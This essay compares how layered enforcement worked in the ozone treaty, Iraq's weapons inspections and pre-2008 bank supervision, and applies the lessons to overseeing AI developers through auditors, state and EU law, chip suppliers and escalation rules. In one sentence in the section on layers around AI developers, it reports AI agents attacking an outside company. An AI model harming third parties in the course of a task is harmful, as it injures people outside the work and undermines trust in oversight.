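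China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was created. Because they also faced the trade restrictions, we can't tell whether the fund or the restrictions mattered more to them. South Korea, a big exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992 without asking for the fund's money, which suggests that the restrictions had some effect on their own. By 2009, every member of the UN had joined.

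The protocol also has a procedure for countries that miss their targets. A committee of ten members hears complaints from countries in the treaty or from its secretariat, and a country can report itself. The committee looks for an "amicable solution" and sends its recommendations to a meeting of all members, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including trading rights. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, describes how Russia became the procedure's most serious test.

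### Russia asks for more time

In May 1995, Russia warned that it couldn't phase out CFCs and related chemicals by January 1, 1996, as it had promised. It was the only producer in its region and the main supplier to at least 20 countries. It was also more than $54 million behind on its payments to the Multilateral Fund, arguing that it was now poorer than many of the countries it was supposed to help.

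The members responded that December, over Russia's objections. UNEP's *Decision VII/18* let Russia export the chemicals to neighbours such as Belarus and Ukraine, as long as nobody re-exported them. It also recommended financial help, but made the payments conditional on settling any questions about Russia's reports.

As an industrialized country, Russia didn't qualify for the Multilateral Fund. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a larger environmental fund, stepped in for such countries, according to a GEF evaluation. The GEF required the compliance committee's endorsement before it would pay, so the committee, which had no money of its own, could now hold up GEF funding.

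In 1996, Russia consumed 13,955 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how destructive each is, when it should have consumed none. But its consumption of CFCs had fallen by 41% in a year. Under UNEP's 1998 *Decision X/26*, Russia would keep its good standing and its aid as long as it met a timetable. If it didn't, the members might cut off its trade in the chemicals.

Ten donor countries had just committed $19 million to close Russia's CFC factories, on top of $10 million from the GEF, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. Most of the money would compensate seven companies that could together make about 140,000 tonnes a year, and some would pay experts to monitor the closures, edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants* reports. Even if the companies had received all $29 million, they would have got only about $207 per tonne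 of annual capacity. Russia stopped production in December 2000, roughly six months late.

This was a fairly easy case because Russia never disputed the treaty's goal and its economy was shrinking. Still, the aid gave Russia something to lose, and the threat to its trade made it risky to take the money and carry on producing. When Russia broke a trade rule again in 2009, by exporting 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs to a country that had not joined the relevant amendments, the members took no further action because Russia had already tightened its controls (UNEP's *Decision XXIII/27*).

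### The CFC-11 nobody declared

The protocol relies on governments to report their own production, and by 2006 they were reporting almost no CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. In May 2018, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al.) showed from air samples that emissions had been rising since 2012. The estimated increase was 25%, or 13,000 tonnes a year (give or take 5,000), though changes in the atmosphere might account for up to half of it.

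The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then bought and tested chemicals from Chinese suppliers. In *Blowing It* (2018), EIA reported evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces were using CFC-11. Yang (2024) explains in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* that China had tightened its building standards and begun to phase out a legal substitute, which raised the substitute's price and may have tempted small manufacturers back to CFC-11.

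A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used stations in South Korea and Japan to locate much of the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. Eastern China's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40% to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Nobody could trace the rest, partly because few stations cover other regions.

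China's own inspectors had found very little of this. China Daily reports that from 2010 to mid-2018 they uncovered 14 cases related to CFC-11, involving 84 tonnes, or about 1% of one year's extra emissions from eastern China.

At a meeting in July 2018, the Chinese delegation called the EIA's accusations baseless. Japan warned that it might struggle to maintain its level of support for the Multilateral Fund if recipients were still producing CFC-11. By November, China had admitted that its monitoring was "extremely weak." It promised the fund's committee regular progress reports, and the committee suggested an outside study of what had gone wrong.

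China described the crackdown in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Officials inspected 1,172 companies in late 2018 and destroyed three secret factories over about a year, one of them behind a seafood workshop. They also monitored carbon tetrachloride, the main ingredient of CFC-11. From June 2019, the ministry stationed officials in two-week shifts at all sixteen Chinese companies that produced it as a by-product. Ten makers of a legal refrigerant set up a hotline for tips, with rewards of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000).

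The penalties were small. The 2018 campaign led to fines for six companies, totalling 1.4 million yuan, or about $34,000 each. The first prison sentence was ten months, for the head of a company that also forfeited 1.4 million yuan in profits and paid a fine of 700,000 yuan (China Daily). By the rule F ≥ g(1 − p)/p, which applies when a company also forfeits its gain, these penalties were enough only if

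0.7 ≥ 1.4 × (1 − p)/p, or p ≥ 2/3.

The fine would have deterred only a company that thought it had at least a two-thirds chance of getting caught. This company evidently thought the risk was lower, since it kept buying CFC-11 until June 2019, almost a year into the crackdown, according to the court record on InforMEA.

By 2019, eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, lower than before the rise. The scientists, the EIA and the donors made the violation hard to ignore, but only the Chinese government could close the factories. The compliance procedure contributed least, because the members never formally ruled that China had broken the treaty.

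Measurements of related chemicals suggest that production was already declining in 2017 or 2018, so some of the fall may have happened before the scientists published. The foam made in the meantime may contain up to 112,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will leak out over decades. Yang reports that detections of two other controlled gases put China under suspicion again in 2023 and 2024.

### Iraq's hidden weapons

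The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iraq's nuclear sites throughout the 1980s. Its inspectors checked that the nuclear material Iraq had declared was still there, but they had no routine way to look for anything undeclared. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working on a bomb, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre that inspectors visited about twice a year. Israel had bombed a reactor there in 1981, and the secret programme grew afterwards.

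The UN Security Council banned trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. After a coalition drove the Iraqi army out, the council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept the sanctions in place until it complied. Inspectors could go anywhere, and in June 1991, after a defector described Iraq's equipment for enriching uranium, they chased a convoy carrying it away while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

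Over the next seven years, inspectors dismantled the nuclear programme and supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Until July 1995, Iraq denied making biological weapons. By then, inspectors knew from foreign suppliers that it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Sanctions gave Iraq a reason to cooperate, the threat of force discouraged it from expelling the inspectors, and the inspectors found out what there was to destroy.

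The arrangement collapsed in December 1998, when Iraq obstructed the inspectors, the UN withdrew them, and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Journalists then revealed that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. Inspectors didn't return until November 2002, under threat of invasion. They found no active weapons programme, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

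The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found no sign of a biological weapons programme after 1996. Saddam had hoped to rebuild once sanctions ended, and had let others suspect he still had weapons, partly to deter Iran.

So the combination had largely worked, but the governments enforcing it didn't believe it. Several of them relied on the same informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile germ laboratories. Iraq also had little reason to remove every doubt, because American officials had said that sanctions would continue while Saddam was in power.

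Ordinary Iraqis suffered far more than their leaders. The economy collapsed, and most families depended on food rations. A 1999 survey suggested that half a million more young children had died than would have if earlier trends had continued. Later surveys found no such rise, and researchers concluded in 2017 that Saddam's government had manipulated the data, so the true toll is unknown. From 1996, the UN let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, and the government took about $1.8 billion in bribes from companies in the program. The war that followed had killed more than 100,000 civilians by 2011.

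### How the nuclear inspectors changed

The IAEA had been checking whether a country's declarations were correct, and after Iraq it also had to check whether they were complete. It adopted some new methods in the early 1990s and gained others through the Additional Protocol, an agreement it has offered to states since 1997.

| | Before 1991 | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| What states declare | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, enrichment research and the manufacture of key equipment |
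| Where inspectors go | Agreed points in declared plants | Any building on a nuclear site and some places elsewhere, usually with 24 hours' notice |
| What they collect | Accounts and measurements of declared material | Also dust and other samples that can reveal undeclared work |
| What they compare it with | Mostly the state's own records | Satellite images, trade data and intelligence from governments |

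The new methods worked in North Korea in 1992, when samples suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. But North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspect sites and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA took the case to the Security Council, where China opposed sanctions.

The Additional Protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021. The reform therefore improved detection much more than the other steps of enforcement.

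### Bank supervision before 2008

In the early 2000s, American lenders made millions of mortgages to people who couldn't repay them, and banks bundled these loans into securities for investors. Several parties, including rating agencies and government supervisors, were supposed to catch bad loans.

The banks that created mortgage securities paid the rating agencies to rate them. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the commission that investigated the financial crisis. Supervisors had built these ratings into their own rules, which required a bank to hold $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary mortgages but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated mortgage securities. A wrong rating therefore misled both the supervisor and the investors who trusted it.

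Extra agencies made this worse, because a bank could shop around. Suppose each of three agencies would wrongly approve 20% of bad securities, independently of the others. If all three had to approve, only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the bad ones would get through. If the bank needed just one approval and could choose the agency, the share would be

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

In practice banks often needed two ratings, but they still gained from having a choice.

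Better information did exist. Clayton, a company that checked samples of loans for the banks, found that 28% failed to meet the lenders' standards. The banks bought many of these loans anyway and mostly didn't tell investors.

The supervisors also competed for business. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and banks could switch to another agency. Washington Mutual provided up to 15% of the office's income. From 2004 to 2008, the office's examiners recorded more than 500 serious problems at Washington Mutual, but their superiors did little to make the bank fix them. The agency that insured the bank's deposits had backup powers and was more worried, but the office restricted that agency's access to the bank. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the office.

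### What the better combinations had in common

I chose these cases because people know how they ended, so they can suggest what matters but can't show how often layering works.

**Independent information** makes the clearest difference. Air samples revealed the CFC-11 violation and suppliers' records revealed Iraq's germ programme, and the violator controlled neither source. The financial enforcers, by contrast, mostly relied on the same ratings. Governments also need independent evidence to know when a violator has stopped, as in Iraq's case.

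A fallback enforcer has to be free of the pressure that stopped the first one and able to gather its own evidence. The deposit insurer had its own money at stake, but without full access it couldn't do much. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, found a similar weakness in arms control, where states tend not to demand special inspections of a violator backed by a great power. They want an AI treaty to start inspections automatically when data on chips or electricity look suspicious, so that no government has to make the accusation.

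Rewards pay for compliance, and donors can easily carry out a threat to withdraw them as a sanction. Japan, for example, did not need permission to question its contributions to the Multilateral Fund. Rewards would have been much less useful for Washington Mutual, which already profited from breaking its own standards.

The last condition is a clear order of escalation. Russia knew which targets it had to meet, by what date, and what might happen if it missed them. Iraq faced governments that disagreed about what would count as enough, and Washington Mutual could ignore repeated warnings because they had no consequences.

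Some proposals for AI that look layered don't meet these conditions. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare hardware limits, chip tracking and regulation to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if any one is missing. If each works 90% of the time and their failures are independent, all three work at once only 73% of the time (0.9³). Their proposal also needs backups for each leg.

### The layers around AI developers

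The table applies these conditions to the enforcers that already exist for AI, or could act soon.

| Layer | What it can see | What it can impose | Failures it shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | Everything inside the company, if staff look | A delayed or cancelled release | Pressure from rivals; gaps in the company's own monitoring |
| Outside auditors | Records the developer provides | A critical report | Missing records; dependence on the developer's fees |
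| State law | Incident reports, tips and subpoenaed documents | Fines of $1–3 million per violation; court orders | Missing records; federal laws that override the states; reliance on AI companies' taxes |
| Federal agencies | Subpoenaed documents and export records | Court orders, export limits and prosecutions | Missing records; pressure from the president |
| European Union | Documents it demands and its own tests of models | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; limits on sales | Missing records; American trade threats |
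| Chip suppliers and cloud providers | Sales, customers' identities and hours of use | Refusal to supply | Lost revenue; investments in developers; changes in American export policy |
| Other states | Satellite images, chip trade and intelligence | Trade restrictions, sabotage or force | Fear of losing the race; weak evidence on small sites |

Several of these enforcers could fail together for two main reasons. First, the auditors, the states, the federal agencies and the EU all depend heavily on what a developer records and hands over. Someone outside the company may still notice a violation, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it, but only if the violation affects them. Second, the American president can pressure the states, the federal agencies, the EU and the chip suppliers, though some more than others.

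Having both California and the EU enforce rules helps against political pressure, because a tariff threat against the EU doesn't stop a state attorney general. California can also fall back on older laws, as it did when it sued OpenAI. But combining the two helps little when records are missing. Sharing inspectors who can read a developer's logs directly would help more with that problem.

Auditors are the layer most likely to repeat the failures of 2008. The White House accord lets each developer choose its own auditor, so a developer could look for a lenient one, as banks chose among rating agencies. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors and paying them from a common levy on developers.

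The table includes almost no rewards. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies an easier way to show compliance, but nobody pays them to test more carefully. Governments could reward careful testing, for example by buying only from developers that pass independent tests.

The layers also have no agreed order of escalation. A serious incident could interest California, New York, the Federal Trade Commission and the EU, and each might wait for another to act. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable. That would provide a clear last step, but most of the institutes lack the legal powers they would need.

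### Speed, dual use and the size of the prize

The historical combinations worked slowly. About six years passed between the first rise in CFC-11 emissions and the paper that reported it, a delay the ozone layer could withstand. The IAEA agreed on its Additional Protocol six years after the Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that inspection rules from 1997 still largely suit chemical weapons, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An AI agreement would need to let inspectors update their methods without renegotiating the treaty.

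Dual use makes violations of AI rules harder to recognize, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. By contrast, a laboratory can tell whether foam contains CFC-11, and sarin has no civilian use. Inspectors would have to judge how dangerous a model is, but Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute saying that tests can't yet certify a model as safe. People who can make such judgments are also expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier developers.

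The Montreal Protocol could be enforced even though it covers carbon tetrachloride, which also has lawful uses. China handled this by monitoring all sixteen companies that produced the chemical. Authorities could track AI chips in much the same way, but they would still have to find out what the chips were being used for after delivery.

The hardest difference to overcome is the size of the potential gain. The foam company whose head went to prison had made about $200,000 from CFC-11 in roughly three years, and legal substitutes cost somewhat more. A fund can cover a gap like that, and it could also cover the cost of testing an AI model for a few extra weeks. But if a developer believes superintelligence is worth $10 trillion, the $265 million that the Multilateral Fund granted China in 2011 would be less than 0.003% of that, and no donor could afford to pay the developer to give it up.
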